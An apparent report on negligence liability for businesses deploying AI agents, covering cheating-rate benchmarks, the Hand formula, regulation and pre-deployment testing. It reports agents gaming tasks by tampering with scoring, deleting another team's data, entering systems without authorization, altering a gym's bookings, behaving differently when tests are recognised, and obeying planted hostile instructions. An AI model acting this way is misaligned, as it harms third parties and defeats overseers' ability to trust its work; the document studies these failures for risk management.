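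Some information on incidents is public. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, includes 25 incidents in which an agent both overreached and deceived. Suppliers also publish some of their own failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems without authorization. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, and they lacked the safeguards of the released versions, which limits what a buyer can infer from these cases. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four, so a buyer should not treat a clean record as proof that nothing has gone wrong.

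A supplier's warning about the exact task is more serious. If the supplier's manual advises against letting the agent control heating unattended, a company that does so anyway is in much the same position as the gun shop that Janet Delana had phoned with a warning.

### Published cheating rates

A buyer can now also look up how often different models cheat. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, one of which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent cheats if, for instance, it tampers with the scoring or crosses a boundary to reach its goal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

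Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios and scored each model by the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Faisal adds that the scenarios covered 11 environments and that the testers repeated each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0%. The rates were much higher for xAI's Grok 4.7, at 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%.

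The margins of error are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5 the interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it would be hard to call a buyer careless for choosing a model at 8% over one at 4%. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large for the margins of error to explain. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which is a reason for some caution about its results.

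Suppose the property company buys an agent built on Gemini 3.8 Flash in 2027 without looking at these figures, and the agent meets its energy-saving target by turning off a boiler. The company's weakest defense in court would be that nobody had looked. C.H. Robinson had made several checks and still faced a jury over a score that was on the acceptable side of the cutoff. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest cheating rate among 20 models, which is a much clearer warning than that score.

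The company could argue more persuasively that it is a landlord, and that nobody expects landlords to follow AI safety research. The database in *Schramm* was the government's own and covered the broker's trade, whereas Gray Swan's tracker is a startup's new website. A landlord buying software to draft letters is rather like the casual shipper who may assume that nothing is wrong. That comparison gets weaker once the agent controls heating and doors. And even a buyer who has never heard of Gray Swan can easily ask the system provider which model the agent uses and how it did in independent tests.

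The company's best answer would be that it had better evidence. The figures come from tests of a model in Gray Swan's scenarios, but the company bought a complete agent, which may have fixed rules that prevent most shortcuts. If the company had tested that agent on its own work and found no cheating, a court might reasonably give that test more weight than the public score.

Other studies support this argument by showing that cheating rates vary with the test and the instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Strict warnings against cheating cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more under a warning. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK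 tested for cheating cheated* gives the institute's rates for individual models, which are much closer together than Gray Swan's: 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs each. The institute tested older models on different tasks, so its figures neither confirm nor refute Gray Swan's.

The property company therefore cannot multiply its 2,000 consequential actions a month by 62.8% to predict how many will involve cheating. An agent with a low score may still fail to recognize a gas leak or be easy for outsiders to manipulate. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the strongest against hidden hostile instructions, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's models filled the top seven places on cheating. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also makes it harder for buyers to judge how closely the items resemble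 their own work.

Even when an organization was clearly careless in choosing a contractor, the comment on section 411 limits its liability to harm that results from the quality that made the contractor a bad choice. If the agent turned off the boiler to meet its energy target, the tenant can connect the shutdown to the agent's known tendency to take shortcuts. If the agent confused two addresses, its cheating rate is irrelevant, and the tenant would have to show that a careful buyer would have discovered this other weakness. Section 411, like section 390, covers only physical harm, so it does not help the repair firm.

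### When the supplier changes the model

BFI-NY signed a contract with World Carting, but ATI's trucks turned up and BFI-NY loaded them. World Carting had agreed not to subcontract without written permission, which it never requested. BFI-NY's staff thought the two firms were the same. Justice Long held that the claim could go ahead even though BFI-NY had never contracted with ATI. The duty to inquire also continued after the hiring. World Carting's insurance certificate had expired two months before the accident, and nobody had asked for a new one.

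A model update can replace the worker in a similar way, while the agent's name and login page stay the same. The new model may be better. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, compared with 4.1% for its successor, Claude Opus 5.5. But a system provider could also move its customers from Gemini 4 Neon to Gemini 3.8 Flash to save money, which would raise the underlying model's cheating rate from 8.0% to 62.8%. The property company's earlier checks would then be of little use in judging the agent it now had.

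A model that came out last week also has little history, so an absence of reported incidents doesn't mean much. Midpage's *Scott v. Milosevic*, a summary of another trucking case, describes a carrier that had only recently entered the business. The court left for trial the question of whether the company that hired the carrier had investigated it well enough. But faults in a model's previous version may still be relevant. In *Schramm*, the judge took account of a safety problem at the trucking firm's predecessor. If the previous version of a model ignored approval steps, the company should ask what the developer did about it.

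The comparison has limits. ATI's name was on its truck, but a deployer may be unable to tell that its provider has changed models. If the provider changes them secretly, it is the more obvious party to blame. Minor updates, such as a new button on the screen, also don't make an agent a different worker, so the deployer needs to inquire again only after a larger change, such as a new underlying model or a new power to operate equipment.

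The property company should ask for a contract that requires notice of such changes and lets it keep the old version while it repeats its checks. A small customer may not get those terms, but it can still ask the provider each month which model is running. If the model has changed, the customer's staff can handle heating and door requests until they have checked the new one.

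## Deciding how much care is enough

Even a well-chosen agent makes mistakes. The property company has to decide how much time and money to spend on catching them, and a court may later decide whether it spent enough. The legal standard is reasonable care in the circumstances, which doesn't specify an amount. In the United States, a jury usually applies it. Lawyers on both sides argue from the size of the danger, the cost of reducing it, what similar businesses usually do, and any relevant statute or official advice.

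### The Hand formula

The best-known way of weighing a danger against the burden of a precaution comes from a dispute over a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* lay at a pier in New York harbor with a cargo of flour. Two men from a tug adjusted its mooring lines badly, and it drifted off with five other barges and struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near its bottom. The bargee, who looked after the barge, had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat.

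In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, had to decide whether a barge's owner should bear part of the loss for leaving the barge unattended. Judge Learned Hand made the owner's duty depend on three variables: the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the injury if it did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if B is less than P times L.

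The formula shows why there could be no fixed rule on when a bargee must be aboard. A storm or a crowded harbor raises P, but B, the burden of keeping a bargee aboard, counts too. Hand wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The bargee had been away for 21 hours without an excuse, while tugs were constantly moving barges in and out. Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and left open whether this also applied at night. The owner had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

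Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the useful comparison is between what a precaution costs and how much it would reduce the expected loss.

### The property company's numbers

Suppose the company's agent makes a serious error in 0.1% of its consequential actions. In a month of 2,000 actions, that means two errors on average. If the average error does $10,000 of harm, the expected monthly loss is $20,000. The company could have an employee check each action before it takes effect. Each check takes three minutes, which costs $2 at $40 an hour, and the checks catch 60% of the serious errors.

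Checking everything would take 100 hours and cost $4,000 a month. It would avert $12,000 of harm, so the formula seems to require it when all the actions are considered together. If the 200 irreversible actions, such as payments the company cannot recall, carry $18,000 of the expected loss, the company can consider them separately from the rest.

| Actions checked | Monthly cost | Expected loss averted | Does the formula require it? |
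|---|---|---|---|
| The 200 irreversible actions | $400 | $10,800 | Yes |
| The other 1,800 actions | $3,600 | $1,200 | No |
| All 2,000 together | $4,000 | $12,000 | Only for the 200 |

Each $2 check on an irreversible action averts $54 of harm, while each check on any other action averts about 67 cents. A lawyer who argued from the totals alone would miss that checks on irreversible actions are a tenth of the work but produce nine-tenths of the benefit.

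The company may still owe some cheaper precaution for the other 1,800 actions. If a fixed rule in the software cost $300 a month and halved the expected loss on those actions, it would prevent $1,000 in expected losses, so the company should adopt it.

If the company checks only the irreversible actions, $9,200 of expected loss remains each month. When a company has taken every precaution that was worth its cost, the victims of the remaining errors usually cannot recover damages for negligence, which is one reason some lawyers favor strict liability.

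### Uncertain odds and losses without a price

No company knows its error rate this exactly, and confirming a rate as low as 0.1% would take a large trial. But the conclusion about irreversible actions hardly depends on the estimate, because the expected loss on them would have to be 27 times smaller before a $400 check stopped being worthwhile. The conclusion about the other 1,800 depends on it more, because the company would have to check those too if the expected loss on them were more than three times as large. A deployer therefore needs better evidence to justify skipping checks with the formula than to justify making them.

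The $10,000 is harder to justify. It has to include everyone's losses, not just those the company would pay for itself, and some losses have no market price, such as the harm to a tenant who gets pneumonia in a cold apartment. The burden can also be larger than the wage bill. If a check delays an urgent repair until morning, the tenant's wait is part of B.

The same appeals court faced these difficulties in a case about the Staten Island ferry. In October 2003 the ferry hit a concrete pier at full speed with about 1,500 people aboard, and eleven died. The exhausted pilot had lost awareness of his surroundings, and nobody else was keeping watch. Judge Katzmann applied Hand's formula in *In re City of New York* (2008). A second person on watch would have cost the city little, because the crew was already on board. A pilot's collapse at the critical moment was very unlikely, but the harm could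 be enormous. Katzmann found the comparison inconclusive and called the test "more of an analytic framework than an actual formula".

That seems the right way for a deployer to use it too. The arithmetic works well for showing that a check is clearly worthwhile when it adds little burden and the action is dangerous. It helps much less with a remote chance that the agent will kill someone. For that kind of risk, the ferry court looked instead at what other operators did and what the regulator required.

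### What other deployers do

Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, partly because a precaution that nobody takes may be impractical. Katzmann noted that courts do not lightly presume a whole industry negligent. But they can, as Hand had shown in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing barges along the coast in 1928 when two of the barges sank in a gale. The crews of other tows had heard a forecast and taken shelter. The crews of the two tugs missed a warning of worse weather because their radios were not working.

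Only one shipping line equipped its tugs with radios, so the owner had done no less than most of its competitors, but Hand still held the tugs liable. He reasoned that common practice is usually prudent, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, so the court makes the final decision. According to Whitney's edited text of *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand added that where some had thought the device necessary, they were right and the others were "too slack".

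Businesses have not used AI agents long enough to have many settled customs. If only one large landlord has its staff approve every irreversible payment, the others cannot safely rely on being in the majority, especially when the check costs $400 a month. But one cautious company does not set the standard for everybody. In the ferry case, the victims pointed to Washington State's ferries, which always had two qualified people in the pilothouse, while the city pointed to operators that required one. Katzmann thought neither practice was decisive, because the city's examples were not comparable in size and Washington's practice was not widespread enough to be a custom. A landlord should likewise compare itself with organizations whose agents do similar work on a similar scale.

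A company's own rules can also count against it. New York's written procedures for the ferry generally required both the captain and the assistant captain to be in the pilothouse, but the director of ferry operations admitted he had not enforced this. Katzmann thought the rule was stricter than reasonable care demanded, but the city lost because it had no other policy that would have kept a second person on watch. If the property company's manual requires a manager to approve every payment, and managers routinely skip this step, the company might argue that its manual went further than the law required, but that argument fails if nothing else was catching the errors.

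### Rules that do not quite apply

A safety regulation can settle the standard of care. In American law, a defendant who violates one and injures someone as a result is often negligent *per se*, meaning the violation itself establishes carelessness. A Coast Guard regulation required a second crew member on watch in or near the pilothouse, but it didn't apply to the Staten Island ferry because it covered only ships that carried passengers for hire, and the ferry was free. Katzmann adopted the regulation's content anyway, because the price of a ticket has no rational connection to how many people should be on watch.

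Few binding rules deal with AI agents, so claimants will probably try to use related ones. The most detailed is Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, which covers deployers of "high-risk" systems. A deployer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must notify the supplier and the authorities and suspend use.

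None of this binds deployers yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives December 2, 2027 as the start date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 delayed both start dates, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

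An American judge would have more reason to hesitate over Article 26 than Katzmann had over the Coast Guard's rule. It is foreign law, the EU has deliberately given businesses more time to comply, and an agent that answers tenants' messages may not count as high-risk. A claimant could still argue that a trained overseer and six months of logs are sensible and inexpensive anywhere. In Europe, complying with the article will not be a complete defense, because it leaves a deployer's other duties under EU and national law in place.

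### Official advice

Government agencies have also published advice that has no legal force but that a lawyer can show to a jury. The most cautious is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests considering simpler solutions, including eliminating a low-value process.

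Controlling the heating and door locks of 40 buildings is not a low-risk task, and the sick tenant's lawyer would surely quote this advice. The company could reply that security agencies focus on attacks and did not weigh the benefits of a warm building against the risks. That is a fair point, but a weak defense if the company did not weigh them either. A deployer that departs from the advice should be able to give its reasons, such as a good test record on that task and a person checking any action that cannot be undone.

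The repair firm can cite a more specific warning. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to a news report about an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The agency recommended that a human review, approve and monitor agents' actions, particularly where the agents may interact with other companies' services. Since the property company's agent cancelled strangers' bookings on another firm's system, the company would struggle to argue that nobody had advised deployers to guard against this.

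Singapore's guidance is more useful to an organization that has already decided to give an agent real work. The government launched it in January 2026, and the current version is IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* summarizes its four steps. The organization assesses the risks and restricts the agent's powers, makes humans accountable at critical points, applies technical controls throughout the agent's life, and informs and trains the agent's users.

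The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a May update added case studies of organizations using the framework. Courts may eventually treat such examples as evidence of custom. The update also addresses automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. An employee who approves a long run of correct payments may stop reading them, and the 60% catch rate in the example would then be too high. But a reviewer who caught only 10% of the errors in the irreversible actions would still avert $1,800 in losses a month at a cost of $400.

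The Singapore lawyers whom IMDA consulted generally thought that a business with insufficient safeguards over what it controls would fall below the standard of care, but they found it hard to say what level is reasonable. One possibility they discussed was graduated oversight, in which the deployer monitors routine, low-risk tasks and steps in when something looks wrong, while a human authorizes the more significant decisions. The property company's calculation supports much the same policy.

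Some American states offer legal protection to organizations that follow a recognized framework. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a business a defense to tort claims over a data breach if its security program reasonably conforms to a framework such as the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, protects a defendant if it discovers its own violation through internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance on AI risks or a similar framework.

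Neither law would help the property company much. Ohio's defense covers claims about leaked data, so it would not apply to a claim about cold apartments. The Texas defense covers violations of the act, which only the state's attorney general can enforce, so it would not protect the company from a tenant's negligence claim. Following a framework is still worthwhile because it is evidence of care in an ordinary case, but it does not guarantee that the company wins.

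### The American Law Institute's unfinished principles

American courts may eventually get more specific help from the American Law Institute's project on AI liability. The law professors Mark Geistfeld and Ketan Ramakrishnan are in charge of drafting it. When the institute announced the project in 2024, Geistfeld said there were not yet enough cases to restate, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. He hoped that principles grounded in the common law would help legislatures and regulators with questions such as what counts as "reasonably safe performance" by an AI system.

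In December 2026 the American Law Institute still described *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* as a current project. Its documents were open only to members and participants, and the public has no finished text to cite yet. The participants include judges, tort scholars, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The project also covers only bodily injury and property damage. If the final text keeps that scope, it could help the tenant who fell ill, but probably not the repair firm's customers, who lost bookings.

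### A careful person or a careful organization

A court could compare the property company with a careful employee doing the agent's job or with a careful organization deploying an agent. The best argument for the employee comparison is Ayres and Balkin's rule that replacing a person with software should not lower the duty of care. Under this rule, if a careful night clerk would have phoned the tenants before turning off the heating, the company could not excuse the shutdown by saying that its agent had no telephone. The rule also preserves legal standards higher than ordinary care, so a company that uses AI to do the work of a fiduciary, someone such as a trustee who must put the client's interests first, would owe the client the highest care.

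The rule works well as a minimum. It is less helpful when an agent is better than people overall but makes mistakes that a sensible person would not. Suppose a company's driverless taxis have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but occasionally one drives past barriers that almost any human driver would notice and into a road closed for construction.

The taxis' good record is an average over every kind of road, so a court would learn little from it about how they handle closed ones. If a taxi hit a construction worker on a closed road, and the company could easily have kept its cars off such roads, the record would be a weak defense.

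The question in a negligence case is whether the defendant left out a precaution it should have taken, so an organization should not avoid liability just because its agent makes fewer errors than the average person. Suppose the property company's staff used to make three serious errors a month, and the agent makes two. Tenants are better off, but the company could still avert $10,800 of harm for $400, and a careful organization would do so. New York made a similar argument about its ferry, pointing out that nobody requires a second driver on a bus. Katzmann agreed that people accept the risk of a driver's sudden collapse in many settings, but held that a large ferry needed a second person on watch. The pilot's consistently good reviews and more than ten years' experience on the ferry did not change the result.

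The staff's error record matters more when the proposed precaution is to stop using the agent. If the company gave all the work back to its staff, it could expect one more serious error a month. That $10,000 of extra harm belongs in B, along with the wages. A claimant therefore has to account for the staff's worse record when arguing that the company should never have used an agent, but not when arguing only that someone should have checked the irreversible actions.

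The careful organization is the better main test, because the company decides what the agent may do, who watches it and how much to spend on checks. The careful employee test should remain as a minimum, so that no tenant gets less care because software has replaced a clerk. An organization can also see patterns that no clerk could. If the agent misreads addresses in the same way in all 40 buildings, a manager who looks at the records can find the pattern and correct it.

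What counts as careful will change as agents improve. In discussing false statements by language models, Ayres and Balkin thought in 2024 that users had to verify what a model produced, but that some models might one day be reliable enough to trust. Better models would lower P and so justify fewer checks. They would also make it cheaper to prevent harm that people now accept, such as a boiler failing at midnight and staying off until the office opens. A landlord that refused to use a cheap and reliable agent to handle such failures could eventually be held liable, as the owner of the tugs without radios was.

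## Testing the agent before it starts work

A company that has chosen its agent carefully still doesn't know how the agent will behave with the company's own records, equipment and customers. It can learn a good deal by testing the agent before it starts work. A few easy requests are a weak test, because an agent that makes a serious error once in a thousand actions will almost always pass. A test program that the company could defend in court starts from the harm the company is trying to prevent.

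### From a list of harms to a small start

The property company should first list the outcomes it most fears, such as heating turned off in an occupied building in January, a door opened to a stranger, a missed gas leak, or one tenant's details sent to another. It should then set the worst test result it would accept for each. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting these minimums before the first run and reporting each measure separately, because an overall score can hide failures at one task. The list can include only harms that somebody has thought of, and the managers might never have imagined their agent cancelling jobs in a repair firm's system.

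IMDA's framework describes how City Developments Limited, a property company in Singapore, tested an internal agent that answers questions from business data. The tests started from a key risk, data leakage. Testers from a consultancy, Knovel Engineering, used seven accounts with different access rights and asked about four areas of the business. They moved gradually from permitted questions to forbidden ones, such as asking about a hotel's revenue from an account limited to property data. They then compared the answers with those that authorized users received.

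The company next needs to build realistic tasks. It can reuse years of tenants' messages with the names removed, and include far more emergencies than a normal month would bring. Old messages cannot cover an emergency that has never happened in these buildings, however. The records behind the tasks should be as untidy as real ones. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 everyday tasks, most of which came with a folder of conflicting and outdated documents. The wording should vary too, because the agent has to treat "boiler's dead" and "no heat since Tuesday" alike. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models five rewordings of each instruction. Most models coped well with technical faults such as failed connections, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently.

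The company then has to test the whole system, which includes the model and its instructions, tools and data. A harness is the software through which a model reads files and takes actions. Koc and colleagues ran the same models in five harnesses, and GPT-6 Astra passed 65.3% of attempts in one and 55.4% in another. A test of the model alone, or of the supplier's demonstration version, is therefore weak evidence about the agent the company will run. For its own tests, the company needs copies of its tenant records, payment system and building controls, so that the agent's actions have no real consequences.

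Testers should check what changed in those copies as well as what the agent wrote. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) tested 16 systems on 555 customer-service and business tasks. In one run, the agent gave an acceptable reply and took the required actions in the right order, but it processed a $15.50 purchase twice, and the customer's loyalty balance ended at 310 instead of 155. Across all the systems, 650 runs had an acceptable reply but failed the full check. An agent can also finish a job correctly but do something unsafe along the way. In tests by Koc and colleagues, 11.2% of the attempts that met every correctness requirement broke a safety requirement. Tests on a copied system can also miss problems, since simulated boiler controls may not jam or lose their connection as real ones do.

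Some of the test inputs should be hostile. An invoice or a tenant's message could contain a hidden instruction to open a door. IMDA also describes a trial by Google and Singapore government agencies in which testers built a malicious chatbot whose replies contained harmful instructions. The agent sometimes followed them and visited arbitrary web addresses. The property company could forge messages from its own managers, or leave a password in a test mailbox to see whether the agent uses it. The password test might have exposed the weakness that later let the agent into the repair firm's booking system. But these tests cover only attacks the testers know about. Even a thousand failed attacks do not give a reliable estimate of the risk, because a real attacker who finds one message that works will send it again.

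After that, the agent can receive live messages and record what it would do, while the staff do the actual work. This brings in requests that no tester would have invented, and at 2,000 consequential actions a month the evidence builds up quickly. However, the agent never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes, because its decisions aren't carried out. Somebody also has to judge each disagreement between the agent and the staff, since the staff will sometimes be wrong.

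Finally, the agent gets real powers on a small scale, perhaps in one building during office hours. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced coding agents this way. It first let only its own employees use them, on less critical systems and without connections to outside tools, and widened their use later. A small start shows how tenants and the real equipment respond. But few rare events will occur during a small trial, and one run in July will barely test how the agent handles heating.

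### How much a clean test proves

If the agent's true failure rate is *p*, the probability that the company sees no serious error in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with an error-free test, statisticians usually set this probability at 5% and solve for *p*. When *n* is large, the answer is about 3/*n*, which they call the 95% upper bound. An agent with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests.

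| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Serious errors a month at that rate | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 0.1% gets this clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 20 | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 | 5% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 1 | 0.2% |

An agent that completes 300 trials without a serious error could still make 20 serious errors a month. An agent that makes two a month, the rate assumed earlier for the property company, would pass all 300 trials about three times out of four. To establish an upper bound of one serious error a month, the company would need about 6,000 clean trials. A single failure among them would raise the bound to about 1.6 errors a month. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) similarly points out that an agent that never succeeds in a set of runs may still have some chance of succeeding.

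Six thousand trials may cost less than expected. Koc and colleagues estimated the cost of model use at $1.10 per attempt for GPT-6 Astra and $0.19 for GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored almost as well. At those prices, 6,000 attempts would cost $6,600 with Astra or $1,140 with Sol. Building the tasks and checking the results would add to that, probably by a lot. But the expected loss in the earlier example was $20,000 a month, so the company could hardly claim that it can't afford a large test.

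The company can also learn more from a small test by choosing the trials well. Only a tenth of the agent's consequential actions are irreversible, so if the company spreads 300 trials evenly over a month's work, about 30 will involve an irreversible action. Even if all 30 are clean, they still allow a failure rate of about 10%, or 20 serious errors among the month's 200 irreversible actions. If the company uses all 300 trials on irreversible actions and all are clean, the failure rate they allow falls to 1%, or two errors a month.

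The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the work to come. Running the same ten messages 30 times each produces 300 results, but if the agent treats each message the same way every time, the company has learned about only ten cases. Ten cases without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%.

The grading also has to be accurate. Koc and colleagues used a model to grade most of their tasks and had people recheck a sample. On safety requirements, people agreed with 81 of the 84 passes they rechecked. At that rate, about 11 of every 300 passes would be wrong, which is too many for a company trying to rule out a 1% failure rate. An employee should therefore check the records of the most dangerous trials.

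### Long tasks and repeated runs

An agent that handles single steps well can still be unreliable on a long job. To deal with a burst pipe, it may have to identify the apartment, find a plumber, check the plumber's insurance, agree on a time, arrange entry and pay the bill. If a job has 20 steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and any failure spoils the result, the job succeeds only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To finish nine jobs out of ten, the agent would need to succeed at about 99.5% of the steps. Agents do better when they notice an error and correct it, and worse when one error causes several more. Testing each step separately would miss both effects, so the company should test the agent on complete jobs.

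The company should also run each job several times, because an agent can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes average success from success on every repeat, which is a stricter measure. Suppose one agent always handles nine kinds of request correctly and always fails at the tenth, while another has a one-in-ten chance of failing at any request. Both average 90%. If each request is run three times, the first agent gets 90% of them right every time, but the second gets only about 73%. The first is also easier to manage, since the company can leave the tenth kind of request to its staff.

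Some developers also report how often an agent succeeds at least once in several attempts. That figure is useful to a programmer who can choose the best of four drafts, but not to a tenant, because the agent's first attempt opens the door.

Several groups measured consistency in 2026. Koc and colleagues gave 19 models three attempts at each task in almost every combination of harness and effort setting, for a total of 84,600 attempts. On average, 42.9% of attempts passed, but the agents passed all three attempts in only 26.5% of cases. Banerjee and colleagues ran their whole set of tasks three times. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) asked 11 agents to find and repair security flaws in 250 pieces of software, with four attempts at each. The last column of the table, calculated from the average pass rate, shows the share of tasks that would have succeeded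 every time if all tasks were equally hard and failures were pure chance.

| Kind of task and model | Attempts at each task | Average success | Success every time | Expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday tasks, GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 62.5% | 48.8% | 24% |
| Customer service and business, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3 | 85.5% | 78.2% | 63% |
| Software repair, GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 64.2% | 55.2% | 17% |
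| Software repair, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 67.1% | 52.8% | 20% |

The share of tasks an agent completes on every run is always lower than its average success rate, but well above what it would be if failures were spread randomly across tasks. The failures must therefore be concentrated in particular tasks. *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (2026) found a similar pattern when GPT-6 Astra followed written directions through simulated buildings. Over six runs of the same 100 tasks, the model always succeeded at 62, always failed at eight and had mixed results on 30. A deployer can find the tasks that keep going wrong by testing many different ones. Tasks with mixed results are harder to detect, because a single run may happen to succeed.

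The choice of measure can also change which agent looks better. Claude Opus 5.5 had the higher average at software repair, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all four attempts for more programs. An agent that is consistent at ordinary work can still have other faults. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the best of the 16 systems at customer service and business tasks, yet it had the highest cheating rate on Gray Swan's public tracker.

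The graders were strict, so these scores are not accident rates. In one everyday task, the agent had to recommend a restaurant and name the files it relied on. It chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts but passed in only 220, and 518 attempts failed only because the answer left out a source. A property company would care much less about a missing file name than about an overlooked gas leak, so it needs its own pass marks.

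### Why good results may not last

An agent may pass a test and still fail at work, most simply because the test was easier than the job. Tenants, for example, write in several languages, send photographs of error codes and mention a smell of gas at the end of a complaint about parking. Tests may also contain mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a well-known customer-service test because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

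A model may also behave differently when its surroundings look like a test. Names such as "Test Tenant 1" or a payment system that never takes any money could reveal the test, and good behavior would then be weaker evidence of how the agent will act at work. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues reviewed every task to make sure that its instructions read like a real request. The company can make its own test realistic by using real messages and believable records. Removing every clue is hard, though, and the company can't tell from a clean result whether any remain.

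Updates can also make a test result out of date. IMDA's framework suggests deciding in advance which changes call for a new review, with a lighter review for small changes to the wording of instructions and a full one for a new model. If the company has kept its test tasks, it can rerun them with little effort. It should also add new tasks from time to time, because its buildings and tenants change.

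The most dangerous weakness may be a flaw that every copy of the agent shares. An agent that misreads the heating schedule can leave all 40 buildings cold on the same night, whereas a clerk who misreads it would affect only one. An average of two serious errors a month could therefore mean a year with none, followed by many in one night.

Buying a second agent to check the first may not solve this, because different models can share a weakness. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) reports that in one class of analytical tasks, 11 of 13 agents did not get every decision right on all three attempts for even one task. Repeating familiar tasks will not expose a shared flaw either. The company needs to test the agent on more varied tasks and introduce it gradually so that a mistake cannot reach every building at once.

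### What counts as careless testing

No general rule sets how many trials a deployer must run, so a court would ask what a reasonable company would have done given the size of the danger. The errors a deployer could make, according to IMDA's working group of lawyers, include using an agent for the wrong task and failing to test it periodically. A deployer would find it hardest to excuse connecting the agent to the heating or the door locks without ever testing the dangerous cases. Testing only the supplier's demonstration version, or skipping a retest after a change of model, would also look bad. But nobody could reasonably expect a deployer to run 6,000 trials of how the agent words its replies about trash collection.

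Even if the company carelessly failed to test the agent, the tenant must show that a proper test would probably have prevented the harm, which can be difficult when failures are rare. Suppose the company ran no tests, and the tenant argues that it should have run 300. If the agent's true failure rate was 0.1%, those trials would have had only a 26% chance of revealing a failure. It would take about 700 trials to make that more likely than not. The tenant has a much better argument if the agent was bad at one particular thing. If it wrongly turned off the heating in 5% of winter energy-saving decisions, 60 trials of that decision would have had a 95% chance of exposing the problem. A court is also more likely to think that a reasonable company would have run 60 trials to check for an obvious danger.

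A small firm that cannot do all its own testing may reasonably leave some of it to its supplier. The IMDA group thought that a system provider should test whether its agent follows instructions and avoids unsafe acts, and should add safeguards if the results are unsatisfactory. It also noted that the developer of the underlying model will not have tested how the model interacts with a particular agent's memory, tools and outside systems. A landlord with 30 apartments could therefore rely on the supplier's evidence that the agent resists known attacks, but should still use its own messages and heating controls to check that the agent recognizes an emergency and leaves the heating on. That might take two employees an afternoon. If the agent only drafts letters that a person reads before sending, it seems reasonable to rely on the supplier for nearly all the testing.

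Relying on a supplier's tests is also more reasonable if the firm asks which version the supplier tested, with which tools, how many times, and what went wrong. Published scores too often come from a single run, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which instead uses ten runs on each of 500 tasks. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a test report should include recurring failures, how often errors occurred, how serious they were, and how well the agent recovered. If the supplier will provide only an average score, the firm has little to rely on.

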